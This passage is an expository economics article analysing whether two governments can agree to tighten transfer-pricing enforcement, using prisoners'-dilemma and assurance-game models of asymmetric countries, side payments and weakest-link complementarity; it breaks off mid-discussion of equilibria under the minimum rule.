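# Can two countries agree to tighten transfer-pricing rules? The prisoners' dilemma and the conditions for mutual agreement

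## Transfer prices, tax rules and the game between governments

A transfer price is the price that one part of a multinational firm charges another for goods or services, such as the price a car maker's engine plant in one country charges its assembly works in another for engines. Because both parts have the same owner, the price doesn't affect the group's total profit before tax, but it does determine which country can tax that profit. Most rich countries tax companies at source, meaning that each government taxes the profit a firm reports on its territory. Where tax rates differ, the firm has a reason to report more of its profit at the lower rate. Economists use the term profit shifting for reporting profit outside the country where the firm earned it in order to pay less tax.

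Governments can limit the manipulation of transfer prices with rules, audits and shared information, all of which cost money. Two governments may both gain from tighter control, yet each may prefer that the other pay for it. Economists have mostly used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, to study whether such governments can still agree.

### How a transfer price moves profit

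Suppose a firm makes a pump for €60 in a country that taxes profit at 30 percent. Its sales affiliate, in a country with a 20 percent rate, buys the pump and sells it to customers for €100. An unrelated distributor would have paid the firm €90, but the firm charges its affiliate €70.

| Per pump | Transfer price €90 | Transfer price €70 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit the plant reports | €30 | €10 |
| Tax in the high-tax country (30%) | €9 | €3 |
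| Profit the affiliate reports | €10 | €30 |
| Tax in the low-tax country (20%) | €2 | €6 |
| Total tax | €11 | €9 |

The firm makes €40 on the pump either way. Lowering the internal price moves €20 of that profit to the low-tax country, where the tax rate is ten percentage points lower, and so saves the firm €2. The high-tax country loses €6 in tax and the low-tax country gains €4. If the plant is in the low-tax country, the firm instead overcharges its affiliate to shift profit back home.

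The firm could cut its tax further by lowering the price from €70 to €60, at which point the plant would report no profit and the tax would fall to €8. The cost of defending a false price limits how far the firm goes. This cost includes accountants, documents and the expected penalty if an auditor rejects the price. Once it exceeds €2 a pump, charging €70 no longer saves the firm money. Models of profit shifting usually assume that the cost rises with the square of the amount shifted, so small distortions are cheap and large ones very expensive. Governments can influence this cost, and so change what firms do without catching every firm.

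Firms can also shift profits through loans and royalties between affiliates, but there is good evidence that they use transfer prices. Clausing (2003) compared prices inside firms with market prices in American trade and found that exporters charged their own affiliates relatively more where the destination country's tax rate was higher, as they would if they were trying to save tax. The total revenue lost to tax avoidance is harder to estimate. Kato and Okoshi (2022), in *Economic Integration and Agglomeration of Multinational Production with Transfer Pricing*, cite an estimate from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, that avoidance by multinationals costs about 10 percent of the world's corporate tax revenue. They also cite Blouin and Robinson (2020), who warn that such estimates can count the same foreign income twice.

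### The arm's length principle and what a government can tighten

Nearly every country with rules on transfer prices starts from the arm's length principle, which says that a transfer price should equal what unrelated firms would have agreed. The OECD sets out the principle in Article 9 of its Model Tax Convention, the template for many tax treaties, and explains how to apply it in a separate set of guidelines. The 38 governments that have signed up to the OECD's recommendation to follow these guidelines are all OECD members, but the guidelines are influential well outside that group. An update in November 2025, described in Bloomberg Government's *Transfer Pricing, Treaty Benefits Reshaped by OECD’s Tax Update* (2026), extended Article 9's reach over loans between affiliates.

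The arm's length principle is often hard to apply. An auditor can look up a market price for copper or wheat, but unrelated firms may never have made a comparable deal for a patented component or the use of a brand name. The auditor then has to argue from similar companies, margins and ranges. Two honest authorities can reach different answers about the same sale, and tax treaties provide a mutual agreement procedure to try to settle such disputes. A government that has adopted the principle therefore still has to decide how strictly to enforce it.

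Countries differ a good deal in how strictly they regulate transfer prices. *Should countries control international profit shifting?* (Peralta, Wauthy and van Ypersele, 2006) draws on a survey of practice by Bartelsman and Beetsma (2003). Some countries did not regulate transfer prices at all, and some had rules that required little of firms. Others required firms to keep written documentation justifying their prices, and a smaller group imposed specific penalties on firms that broke the rules. Bartelsman and Beetsma also found less profit shifting where enforcement was stricter.

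Besides documentation and penalties, a government can hire auditors and inspect more firms. It can require country-by-country reports, in which a multinational lists its profits and taxes in each country where it operates. It can also exchange information with the other country's tax authority, the only one of these tools that requires the other government's cooperation. In the pump example, the high-tax authority sees the plant's books but also needs the affiliate's books to know how much profit went abroad. The other government has access to those books, and it collects an extra €4 a pump as long as the price stays at €70.

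A country's enforcement effort, e, is what it spends on enforcing its transfer-pricing rules. The two countries' efforts together produce the joint enforcement level, E, which determines how costly it is for the firm to shift profits. Because the firm faces a single cost of shifting, whichever government's work has raised it, a country that does nothing may still benefit from its neighbour's spending.

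### Two choices, and why enforcement usually comes first

A government that wants more revenue from multinationals can raise its tax rate or put more resources into compliance (Hindriks and Nishimura 2020, *Taxing Multinationals*). A higher rate widens the gap with the neighbour and gives firms more reason to shift profit. Bartelsman and Beetsma estimated that when one country raises its rate alone, it loses more than 65 percent of the additional revenue to profit shifting. Stricter enforcement makes profit more expensive to move, so the high-tax country can raise its rate with less risk of losing its tax base, and the low-tax country can then raise its own and still have the lower rate.

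This last step gives the low-tax country a possible reason to want enforcement at all. If tax rates are fixed, enforcement only makes it lose the shifted profit. But if enforcement weakens tax-rate competition, the country may gain more from taxing its remaining profit at a higher rate than it loses from having less profit shifted in from abroad. Whether it gains overall depends on the countries and on who pays for enforcement.

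In most models of the problem, governments first choose enforcement, then tax rates, and then firms decide how much profit to shift. Economists solve such a game backwards. They work out how much profit firms will shift at given tax rates, then which rates governments will choose knowing this, and finally how much enforcement each government will want, knowing both.

The usual defence of the order is that enforcement is harder to undo. Hindriks and Nishimura (2017), in *Enforcement Cooperation and Tax Competition Among Asymmetric Countries*, argue that a parliament can change a tax rate more easily than it can change enforcement, which rests on specific laws and on rules for monitoring, inspection and information sharing. Peralta and her co-authors treat control as a matter of reputation, which a country builds over years. Hauck (2018), in *Lobbying and the International Fight Against Tax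 Havens*, uses the same order, arguing that international policies take longer to settle than national ones. In that model, a high-tax country puts pressure on firms that use a tax haven, and the haven lobbies against the pressure.

The argument is stronger for some tools than for others. A treaty on information exchange or a reporting system takes years to build, but a finance minister can cut the audit budget in a single year. The order also affects the models' results, because setting enforcement first commits a government to it and so influences the tax rates that both governments choose later. Hindriks and Nishimura (2025), in *The Enforcement Dilemma of the Global Minimum Tax*, note that if governments in their two-country model chose both instruments at once, the low-tax country would choose no enforcement, because its enforcement could no longer influence either country's tax rate.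 The basic version of their 2017 model has no equilibrium when the choices are simultaneous. The order matters less in the model of Peralta and colleagues, who report that payoffs barely change if governments set taxes before control. Cremer and Gahvari (2000) let governments choose audits and tax rates together. Putting enforcement first is therefore a convention, though there are reasons for it, and a reader who doubts those reasons has less cause to trust the result that the low-tax country is willing to enforce.

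### Prisoners' dilemma or assurance game

Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect. For governments, cooperating would mean enforcing the rules strictly, and defecting would mean leaving the work to the other government. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first and B's second. The numbers are arbitrary, since only their order matters for the definition.

| Prisoners' dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
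|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore defects whatever B does, and B reasons the same way, so each gets 1. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. Moving to joint cooperation would make both better off, so it would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A prisoners' dilemma is a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

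Now lower one number for each player, the reward for defecting against a cooperator, from 4 to 2.

| Assurance game | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A defects | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Joint defection is still a Nash equilibrium, because a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. But joint cooperation is now one too, because a player who expects the other to cooperate does best by cooperating. The danger is that neither expects it. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability p, A gets 3p on average by cooperating and 1 + p by defecting, so A should cooperate if p is above one half. In the prisoners' dilemma, cooperating gives 3p and defecting gives 1 + 3p, so defecting is better by one point however much A trusts B.

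In an assurance game, a credible announcement may be enough to get both governments to tighten their rules, or one may pass its law first and let the other see it. In a prisoners' dilemma, if one government goes first, the other can defect and take the payoff of 4. Cooperation therefore requires a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty of more than one point for defecting. Hindriks and Nishimura (2017) point out that no global institution exists to impose such a penalty on governments.

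Both tables assume that each player gains from joint cooperation, which may be false for countries of unequal size. Suppose cooperation gave A 6 and B one half, where joint defection gave them 1 each. B would be right to refuse, even though the total would rise from 2 to 6.5. It would be rejecting a bad bargain rather than free-riding on one it wanted others to keep. A could pay B to agree, but many of the models exclude such payments. The size of the gap between countries also matters because unequal markets open the tax gap that triggers profit shifting, as Chen and Hindriks (2021) observe in *International Enforcement Cooperation and Leadership Against Profit Shifting*.

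In their survey of earlier work, Kato and Okoshi write that studies of competition for profit-shifting multinationals "typically find" that regulating transfer prices leads to a prisoners' dilemma. They cite Peralta and her co-authors, the 2019 journal version of Hauck's paper, and the 2021 journal version of *Taxing Multinationals*. They explain the dilemma by saying that governments never agree on the policy that maximises world payoffs because each can always do better by departing from it. This meets only half the definition of a prisoners' dilemma, because it doesn't show that each government, as well as the world as a whole, would be better off if both kept to the policy.

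The three works they cite also start from different situations. In the model by Peralta and her co-authors, two governments compete for one factory, and each chooses strict control or none. Hauck models a high-tax country and a haven with opposed instruments, so it is not obvious what cooperation would consist of. In Hindriks and Nishimura's model, two countries of unequal size combine their efforts into one level of enforcement. These models, several later ones and a reform that Chile undertook on its own can be used to test Kato and Okoshi's description. In each case, the description holds only if each government does better by defecting, whatever the other does, and both still prefer the agreement to having none.

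## Two countries whose enforcement efforts add up

Hindriks and Nishimura first set out the model behind *Taxing Multinationals* in their 2017 working paper. This model is the simplest setting for testing Kato and Okoshi's description, because the two countries' enforcement efforts add up and the results are short formulas. The description is right for two equal countries. But if the countries are unequal enough, the smaller one does not want the agreement that would maximise their combined net revenue, so the game over that agreement is not a prisoners' dilemma.

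### How much profit the firm shifts

Country 1 has the larger market because it has more customers, richer customers, or lower costs of supply. Multinationals sell in both countries, and their combined profit is set at 1 so that every amount is a share of the total. Firms earn (1 + ε)/2 of that profit in the large country and (1 − ε)/2 in the small one, where ε is the size asymmetry and lies between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.4, for example, the large country starts with 70 percent of the profit and the small country with 30 percent. The 2017 paper has two firms competing in each market and the later versions have one, but the totals are the same. Taxes don't affect how much the firms produce, so the governments compete only over where firms report their profit.

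Shifting an amount s costs the firm E × s², where E is the joint enforcement level, and saves it (t₁ − t₂) × s in tax. The firm keeps shifting until the next euro costs as much to hide as it saves, which happens at

s = (t₁ − t₂) / (2E).

With a tax gap of two percentage points and E at 0.1, the firm shifts 10 percent of its total profit. This cuts its tax by 0.2 percent of total profit, and it spends half of that saving on concealment. Doubling E at the same tax rates would halve the amount shifted. The model treats the concealment cost as pure waste, although in practice part of it could be fines that a treasury would keep.

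### How governments set their tax rates

By the time governments choose tax rates, they have already paid for enforcement, so each simply maximises its tax revenue given the other's rate. A higher rate brings in more from the profit that stays but drives some profit away. The large country's best rate is half of E(1 + ε) + t₂, and the small country's is half of E(1 − ε) + t₁. Each government therefore responds to a one-point rise next door by raising its own rate by half a point. Only one pair of rates satisfies both formulas:

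t₁ = E(3 + ε)/3 and t₂ = E(3 − ε)/3.

The large country sets a higher tax rate because it loses proportionally less when profit moves out. If either country raised its rate one point above a common level, firms would move the same amount of profit out of it, but that amount would be a smaller share of the large country's tax base.

Both rates are proportional to E, and so is the gap between them, 2εE/3. E therefore cancels out of the formula for shifted profit, leaving ε/3, so once governments have adjusted their rates, firms shift the same amount of profit however strict enforcement is. The large country ends up with (3 + ε)/6 of the profit and the small one with (3 − ε)/6. Multiplying each share by the country's tax rate gives its revenue, aE, where a = (3 + ε)²/18 for the large country and (3 − ε)²/18 for the small one. A country gains a in revenue from each extra unit of E, so a measures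 its stake in enforcement.

The following calculations from the model, for ε = 0.4, show what happens when E doubles.

| | E = 0.1 | E = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Large country's tax rate | 11.3% | 22.7% |
| Small country's tax rate | 8.7% | 17.3% |
| Profit shifted (share of total profit) | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Large country's revenue (share of total profit) | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| Small country's revenue (share of total profit) | 3.8% | 7.5% |

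The small country gains only because both tax rates rise. If the rates had stayed the same, doubling E would have cut its inflow from 13.3 to 6.7 percent of total profit and its revenue from 3.8 to 3.2 percent. As Chen and Hindriks explain, the small country raises its rate by less than the large one, and the wider gap brings the inflow back to its old level. The small country then taxes the same amount of profit as before at twice the rate.

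Hindriks and Nishimura (2025) attribute the exact cancellation to the assumption that governments care only about revenue, so it would be a mistake to rely on it. The cancellation doesn't contradict Bartelsman and Beetsma's finding of less profit shifting where enforcement is stricter, because their comparison is closer to changing E while holding tax rates fixed. But the model implies that tighter enforcement should lead to higher tax rates over time, and the long-run record doesn't obviously support this. Chen and Hindriks cite Tax Foundation figures showing that the average corporate tax rate worldwide fell from about 40 percent in 1980 to about 24 percent in 2020, and note that more and more countries have tightened enforcement. Tax rates could have fallen despite tighter enforcement if firms got better at shifting profit faster than governments got better at stopping them, but the model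 has no term for firms' improvement.

### Why each country does too little alone

In the base model, E is the average of the two countries' efforts, (e₁ + e₂)/2. An effort of e costs a country ηe²/2, where a higher η (eta) makes enforcement more expensive. One equation in the 2017 paper has a misprint that gives this cost as η(e/2)², but the paper's results and the later versions all use ηe²/2.

One more unit of effort by either country raises E by half a unit, which brings country 1 additional revenue of a₁/2 and country 2 additional revenue of a₂/2. Enforcement is therefore a public good, meaning that a country benefits from it whether or not it contributed. A government acting alone counts only its own additional revenue, so it increases effort until the marginal cost, ηe, equals a/2. Its effort is then a/(2η).

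If the two governments instead maximised the sum of their net revenues, they would count both shares, and each would choose the joint-welfare target, an effort of (a₁ + a₂)/(2η). This would double E, and therefore both tax rates, even though the governments would still compete when setting those rates. Both countries would make the same effort, whatever their sizes, because costs rise with the square of effort and an equal split is the cheapest way to reach a given E.

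A country's best effort when acting alone doesn't depend on what its neighbour does, because the two countries' efforts add up. This changes when one country's work is more effective if the other does its part.

### Equal countries face a true prisoners' dilemma

When ε is 0, each country's a is one half. Each government chooses an effort of 1/(4η) when acting alone, and the joint-welfare target is twice that, 1/(2η). If defecting means choosing 1/(4η) and cooperating means choosing 1/(2η), the model gives the payoffs below, in units of 1/(32η), with country 1's payoff first. Hindriks and Nishimura don't present the game as a table, so these payoffs are calculated from their formulas.

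| | Country 2 cooperates | Country 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 cooperates | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| Country 1 defects | 5, 2 | 3, 3 |

If only country 2 cooperates, E is the average of 1/(4η) and 1/(2η), so each country collects 6 units of revenue. Country 1 spends 1 unit on enforcement and keeps 5. Country 2 makes twice the effort at four times the cost, so it spends 4 units and keeps 2.

Each country does better by defecting, since it gets 5 instead of 4 if the other cooperates and 3 instead of 2 if the other defects. But both prefer joint cooperation, which gives them 4 each, to joint defection, which gives them 3 each, so the game is a prisoners' dilemma. Allowing other levels of effort wouldn't remove the dilemma, because 1/(4η) is the best level for a government whatever its neighbour does.

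If η is 3, the lowest value the 2017 paper allows, both countries charge 8.3 percent when they act alone and 16.7 percent when they cooperate. The exact levels matter little because they depend on η, and would be 25 and 50 percent if η were 1, as in the later papers. At any η, cooperation doubles the rates and the ranking of the payoffs stays the same.

The two equal countries charge the same rate, so no profit moves between them, but the possibility that it could move holds their rates down. When both charge 8.3 percent, a country that adds one point raises its rate by 12 percent and loses 12 percent of its tax base, so it gains nothing. With twice the enforcement, it would lose only 6 percent of its base from the same one-point rise, and it would keep raising its rate until it reached 16.7 percent. In either case, an economist who measured lost revenue by looking for shifted profit would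 find no loss, although the countries acting alone collect half the tax they could collect by cooperating. Estimates of the tax lost to avoidance, such as the OECD's 10 percent, may miss this loss if they count only the profit that moves.

Cooperation doubles the rates, but each treasury gains only 1 unit after enforcement costs. Its revenue rises from 4 units to 8, while its enforcement costs rise from 1 unit to 4, using up three quarters of the additional revenue. The two governments gain 2 units in total, while the firms pay 8 units more in tax. The model includes only the treasuries' gain. A government that also cared about the firms' owners, for instance because they were its citizens, would want less enforcement than the joint-welfare target and might not want the agreement at all.

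### Keeping an agreement when the game repeats

The governments in the model play only once, but real governments deal with each other year after year. Suppose they replay the game every year, and each government cooperates until the other defects, after which it defects for good. A government that breaks the agreement gets 5 units instead of 4 in the first year, then 3 instead of 4 in every later year.

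Whether defecting is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, which is the value a government puts today on receiving one euro next year. At a discount factor of one half, the later losses are worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which adds up to 1, the same as the gain. At any higher discount factor, the losses exceed the gain and the agreement holds. The threat is credible in the sense that, once each government expects the other to defect, neither can do better than to defect.

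The minimum discount factor of one half is low. A treasury that borrows at 5 percent has a discount factor of about 0.95, although a government expecting to lose the next election may care much less about later revenue. Slow detection is likely to be a more serious problem. A government can see whether its neighbour has passed a documentation law, but it may take years to notice that the neighbour's auditors have stopped opening files. If detection takes two years, the discount factor must be at least 0.71, and if it takes five years, at least 0.87. With a discount factor of 0.95, the agreement can hold even if detection takes up to 13 years.

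There are two other reasons for caution. Punishing a defector hurts the punisher as much as the defector, so after a breach both governments would gain by forgiving it and starting again. If each expects to be forgiven, the threat of punishment won't deter either from defecting. And repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain, since two governments that each expect the other to defect every year will both defect.

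### When the small country says no

When the countries are unequal, the joint-welfare target is a worse deal for the small one. The target requires each country to raise its effort above the level it would choose alone, in proportion to the other country's stake. The small country has to add a₁/(2η) and the large country only a₂/(2η), so the small country adds more even though it has less to gain from enforcement.

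The small country's additional effort costs it a₁²/(8η), net of the revenue that effort brings in. The large country's additional effort is worth a₂²/(4η) to the small country. The small country therefore gains overall only if 2a₂² is greater than a₁², or equivalently if a₁ is less than √2 (about 1.41) times a₂. Hindriks and Nishimura use this condition in the appendix to their 2025 paper, which misprints a₁ as a₂. The same condition with the countries swapped applies to the large country, which always meets it because its stake is larger.

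The two stakes differ by a factor of √2 when ε is about 0.259, the threshold that Hindriks and Nishimura report. Below this threshold, both countries gain from the joint-welfare target, and above it the small country prefers no agreement. The cost of enforcement, η, doesn't affect the threshold because it scales every payoff equally.

At the threshold, the large country starts with 63 percent of the profit and the small one with 37 percent, a modest ratio of about 1.7 to 1. Many pairs of neighbours are probably well past the threshold. Germany's economy, for example, is roughly seven times the size of Belgium's, although ε measures multinationals' profits rather than national income.

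Repeated play makes the agreement harder to sustain as ε rises towards the threshold. The discount factor that the small country needs to keep to the agreement rises from 0.50 for equal countries to 0.65 at ε = 0.1 and 0.85 at ε = 0.2. At the threshold it reaches 1, which no government that prefers money now to money later can meet. The discount factor that the large country needs falls as the gap grows, to about 0.29 at ε = 0.2, so the small country is more likely to break the agreement.

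The next example sets ε = 0.4, well past the threshold. Hindriks and Nishimura (2021) use this 70/30 split in *Why Minimum Corporate Income Taxation Can Make the High-Tax Countries Worse off* to illustrate the size of the gap. The payoffs below are again calculated from the model, in units of 1/(32η), with small differences due to rounding.

| | Small country, acting alone | Small country, at the target | Large country, acting alone | Large country, at the target |
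|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.06 | 6.12 | 5.23 | 10.46 |
| Enforcement cost | 0.56 | 4.14 | 1.65 | 4.14 |
| Net revenue | 2.49 | 1.97 | 3.58 | 6.31 |

Both countries double their revenue. But the small country has to raise its effort to 2.7 times what it would choose alone. This multiplies its enforcement cost by more than seven, and its net revenue falls from 2.49 to 1.97. The large country's effort rises by a little over half, and its net revenue rises from 3.58 to 6.31.

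Defecting is still each country's best choice whatever the other does, but this is not a prisoners' dilemma, because the small country prefers joint defection to joint cooperation. Repetition can't help either, since the punishment for breaking the agreement would be a return to joint defection. Kato and Okoshi's description therefore fits this model only when the countries are close enough in size, or when the agreement is something other than the joint-welfare target.

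### Paying the small country to agree

The large country could restore agreement by paying the small one. At ε = 0.4, the small country loses 0.52 units by accepting the target and the large country gains 2.74, so any payment between those two amounts leaves both better off. A payment of 1.63 would split the net gain equally, leaving each country 1.11 units better off than without an agreement.

The payment also restores the prisoners' dilemma, because both countries now prefer the bargain to no bargain, but each would still rather take the benefits without making the effort. If the large country pays at the end of each year, after checking the small country's effort, repeated play can sustain the bargain. At a discount factor of 0.95, the range of payments that gives both countries reason to keep to it is only slightly narrower, from 0.58 to 2.57.

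Hindriks and Nishimura mention such transfers but leave them out of the model. They focus on proposals to the OECD, the G20 and the European Union, which often need unanimous consent, so a country that would lose can block them. Open payments for tax enforcement might also be hard to defend to the large country's voters, who would be paying a government that had been taxing profit earned in their own country. Payment could be less direct. Hindriks, Peralta and Weber (2014) proposed a voluntary agreement under which unequal countries share tax revenue, and a large country could also train the small one's auditors or pay for their computer systems.

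### Agreeing on less than the full target

The large country doesn't have to pay if it is willing to ask for less. Suppose that, at ε = 0.4, each country goes only part of the way from the effort it would choose alone to the joint-welfare target. The net revenues, in the same units as before, are these:

| How far both countries go towards the target | Small country | Large country |
|---|---|---|
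| Not at all | 2.49 | 3.58 |
| One third of the way | 2.69 | 4.62 |
| Two thirds of the way | 2.51 | 5.53 |
| All the way | 1.97 | 6.31 |

The small country gains from any agreement that goes less than about 68 percent of the way, and it gains most at about a third of the way. The large country would always like to go further.

Some agreement of this kind exists however unequal the countries are. A government acting alone already raises its effort until a little more would bring in about as much as it cost. The net cost of a further increase therefore grows only with the square of the increase, while the benefit of the neighbour's additional effort grows in direct proportion to that effort, so for a small enough step the benefit is always larger. As ε approaches 1 the room for agreement shrinks, but even then both countries gain if they go less than an eighth of the way. Chen and Hindriks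 prove a similar result for a version of the model in which the two efforts multiply instead of adding up. In that version, a small proportional increase in both efforts always benefits both countries.

The countries' gains also depend on how they divide the extra effort. Moving part of the way to the target still requires the small country to add more effort than the large one. If instead both add the same amount, equal to what the small country would choose alone, the small country's net revenue rises to 3.06 and the large country's to 4.94. Both earn more than they would by going a third of the way to the target.

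Above 0.259, then, the small country has reason to refuse the full target but not all cooperation. Any agreement modest enough to benefit both countries makes the game a prisoners' dilemma again, since each would still gain by leaving enforcement to the other. Modest agreements are also easier to keep. Two equal countries that go halfway to the target need a discount factor of only 0.25, and at ε = 0.4 the small country needs one of about 0.49 to keep to an agreement that goes a third of the way.

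The threshold of 0.259 is therefore less of a barrier than it first appears. Two governments that can pay each other would naturally aim to maximise combined net revenue, because they could then divide the largest possible total. Without payments they have no particular reason to do so, and we might expect them to bargain for something both prefer.

Hindriks and Nishimura conclude in the published version of their paper that tax havens would never agree to cooperate. In the base model, a country with almost no market of its own would reject the full target but would still gain from a small enough joint increase in enforcement effort, because it taxes the profit that arrives. But a haven that charges no tax has no rate to raise and no revenue to gain, so even a modest agreement on enforcement offers it nothing unless another country pays it to join.

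## Enforcement that works only if both countries act

In many real audits, what one country's work achieves depends on what the other country does. In the pump example, the high-tax authority can't tell how much profit went abroad until the other government shares the affiliate's books. When efforts simply add up, by contrast, an hour of audit work in one country raises the cost of profit shifting by the same amount whether or not the other country employs any auditors.

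Suppose the authority gets the records and corrects the price from €70 to €90, which adds €20 to the plant's taxable profit. The low-tax country has already taxed that €20, so the firm is taxed twice unless that country refunds the €4 it collected. Preventing double taxation is one of the main purposes of a tax treaty. Hindriks and Nishimura argue in their 2017 paper that the low-tax country therefore has a veto. In the mutual agreement procedure, it can block the correction by siding with the firm's experts, who defend the lower price. The veto is weaker in practice, since many treaties only require the two authorities to try to agree, and a determined high-tax country can leave the firm taxed twice. Still, an audit is worth less if the other country disputes the result.

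### From addition to the weakest link

In the extreme case, which economists call the weakest-link rule, the joint result depends entirely on whoever does least. The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced this idea in 1983 with an imaginary island called Anarchia, an example retold in *Institution formation in weakest-link games* (Caparrós, Blanco and Finus, 2025). The island is round, and each citizen owns a slice running from the centre to the sea. Everyone builds a dike along their own stretch of coast, and no government sets the height. Storm water comes in over the lowest stretch, so a citizen who builds higher than the neighbours wastes the extra earth.

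Hindriks and Nishimura use a formula that runs from addition at one end to the weakest link at the other:

E = (0.5 e₁^−ρ + 0.5 e₂^−ρ)^(−1/ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the complementarity of the two efforts, meaning how much each country's effort depends on the other's to be effective. It can take any value from −1 upwards. At ρ = −1, E is the plain average used in the base model. As ρ approaches 0, E approaches the square root of e₁ × e₂, the Cobb–Douglas form. As ρ grows without limit, E approaches the smaller of the two efforts, which is the weakest-link rule.

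If one country makes an effort of 4 and the other an effort of 1, the joint enforcement level is 2.5 under addition, 2 under Cobb–Douglas and 1 under the weakest link. If both make an effort of 2.5, it is 2.5 in all three cases. Complementarity therefore lowers joint enforcement only when efforts are unequal. It also limits what one country can achieve by itself. If its neighbour does nothing, joint enforcement is half the country's own effort under addition, but zero from ρ = 0 upwards.

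The rest of the model stays the same. The joint-welfare target also stays the same, because it involves equal effort from both countries, and equal efforts produce the same E at every ρ. But each government now responds differently to the other. With any complementarity, a government does best to work harder when its neighbour does, because its own auditors then achieve more. Under Cobb–Douglas, a country should raise its effort by 26 percent when its neighbour's effort doubles.

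### How the dilemma fades for equal countries

Two equal countries that act alone each choose an effort of 1/(4η) at any finite ρ, and the joint-welfare target is still 1/(2η). Defecting and cooperating can therefore mean the same as in the earlier payoff table. The table below lists country 1's payoff first, in units of 1/(32η). All figures are calculated from the model.

| | Addition | Cobb–Douglas | Weakest link |
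|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Only country 2 cooperates | 5, 2 | 4.66, 1.66 | 3, 0 |
| Both defect | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Under Cobb–Douglas the game is still a prisoners' dilemma, but defecting against a cooperator yields 4.66 instead of 5. Under the weakest link it yields only 3, less than the 4 from cooperating, so the game becomes an assurance game. A government that halves its effort lowers E to its own level, so it loses half its revenue and saves only the cost of the auditors.

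A country that cooperates alone also does worse under the weakest link than under addition. It keeps nothing instead of 2 units, because it pays for strict enforcement and gets lax enforcement. If country 1 thinks country 2 will cooperate with probability p, cooperating earns it 4p on average and defecting earns it 3 for certain, so it should cooperate only if p is above three quarters. Two governments that would both gain from cooperating could therefore fail to do so if each is only 70 percent sure that the other will cooperate.

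One government can remove much of that doubt by acting first, since the other's best reply is then to match it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports laboratory games in which players moved in sequence. The results strongly supported the prediction that free-riding is lowest under the weakest-link rule.

The change is less abrupt than it looks in the two-choice table, because a government can choose any effort, and at every finite ρ it does slightly better by doing a little less than its neighbour. Under Cobb–Douglas, the best reply to a cooperating neighbour is an effort 26 percent above 1/(4η), which gives a payoff of 4.76. In the repeated game, a government that deviates this way gains 0.76 once and then loses 1 in every later year. The agreement therefore holds at any discount factor above about 0.43, compared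 with 0.50 under addition.

With stronger complementarity, cheating becomes smaller and less profitable. At ρ = 10, cutting effort all the way to 1/(4η) would yield only 3.29, while cutting it by 14 percent from the target yields 4.27, and the required discount factor is about 0.21. The temptation disappears only under an exact minimum rule. Real enforcement systems are unlikely to follow that rule exactly, so complementarity probably leaves some dilemma in place, but a government with even a modest interest in next year's revenue could overcome it.

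### Unequal countries and the published thresholds

The threshold of 0.259, above which the small country rejects the joint-welfare target, applies only to addition. Hindriks and Nishimura compute payoffs numerically and find that the threshold rises steadily with complementarity, to 0.320 under Cobb–Douglas and 0.409 in the weakest-link limit. The large country gains from the target in every case. In terms of profit before any shifting, the most unequal pair that could agree moves from 63/37 under addition to 66/34 under Cobb–Douglas and about 70/30 in the weakest-link limit.

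The payoffs in the weakest-link limit give the same condition on the two countries' stakes as under addition, but with √3 in place of √2. Stakes that differ by a factor of √3 correspond to an ε of 0.409.

Hindriks and Nishimura attribute the higher thresholds to a narrowing gap between the two countries' efforts as complementarity rises. The small country's low effort makes the large country's auditors less effective, so the large country cuts back. The large country's effort is still the higher of the two, which makes the small country's auditors more effective, so the small country does more. The target is the same for both countries, and the closer their efforts are to begin with, the less the small country has to increase its own. The 2020 version of the paper describes the reasoning a little differently, saying that unequal efforts waste more when they are complements, so an agreement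 to equalize them brings a larger gain.

Calculations from the model for ε = 0.4, just inside the highest threshold, show how this works. Efforts and E are in units of 1/η, and net revenues are in units of 1/(32η).

| | Addition | Cobb–Douglas | Weakest-link limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large country's effort, acting alone | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Small country's effort, acting alone | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
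| Joint enforcement level without agreement | 0.254 | 0.246 | 0.237 |
| Small country's net revenue without agreement | 2.49 | 2.21 | 1.95 |
| Small country's net revenue at the target | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.97 |

The last two rows show that the target becomes acceptable to the small country in the last column only because the alternative gets worse. The target itself is worth 1.97 to the small country in every column. Under addition, the small country does well without an agreement because it spends little and benefits from the large country's enforcement. Under complementarity, it loses this free ride and spends more, yet E is lower. Hindriks and Nishimura also note in their 2025 paper that the small country's payoff from cooperating doesn't depend on ρ and that uncoordinated enforcement does more harm when efforts are complements. The large country's net revenue without an agreement rises from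 3.58 to 3.97 because it spends less on audits that its neighbour would let it benefit from anyway.

Inequality between the countries also affects enforcement differently when their efforts are complementary. When their efforts simply add up, a more unequal pair has a higher E, because the large country's extra effort outweighs the small country's reduction. Above ρ = −2/3, which is only a small amount of complementarity, inequality lowers E because the small country's reluctance holds both countries back.

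### The alternative to an agreement

The 0.409 threshold is based on comparing the target with what governments would do without an agreement. But under an exact minimum rule, the model doesn't determine what they would do without one.

At any finite ρ, two countries making equal efforts face the same trade-off as under addition: one more unit of effort by either raises E by half a unit. Raising ρ makes the formula curve more sharply around that point but doesn't change its slope there. This gives a single outcome with positive effort, which Hindriks and Nishimura follow as ρ goes to infinity. If E is instead exactly the minimum of the two efforts, the formula has a corner where they are equal. A country that adds a unit of effort there gains nothing, and one that removes a unit lowers E by a whole unit. Neither country therefore has a reason to change its effort across a range of common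 efforts, all of which are Nash equilibria.

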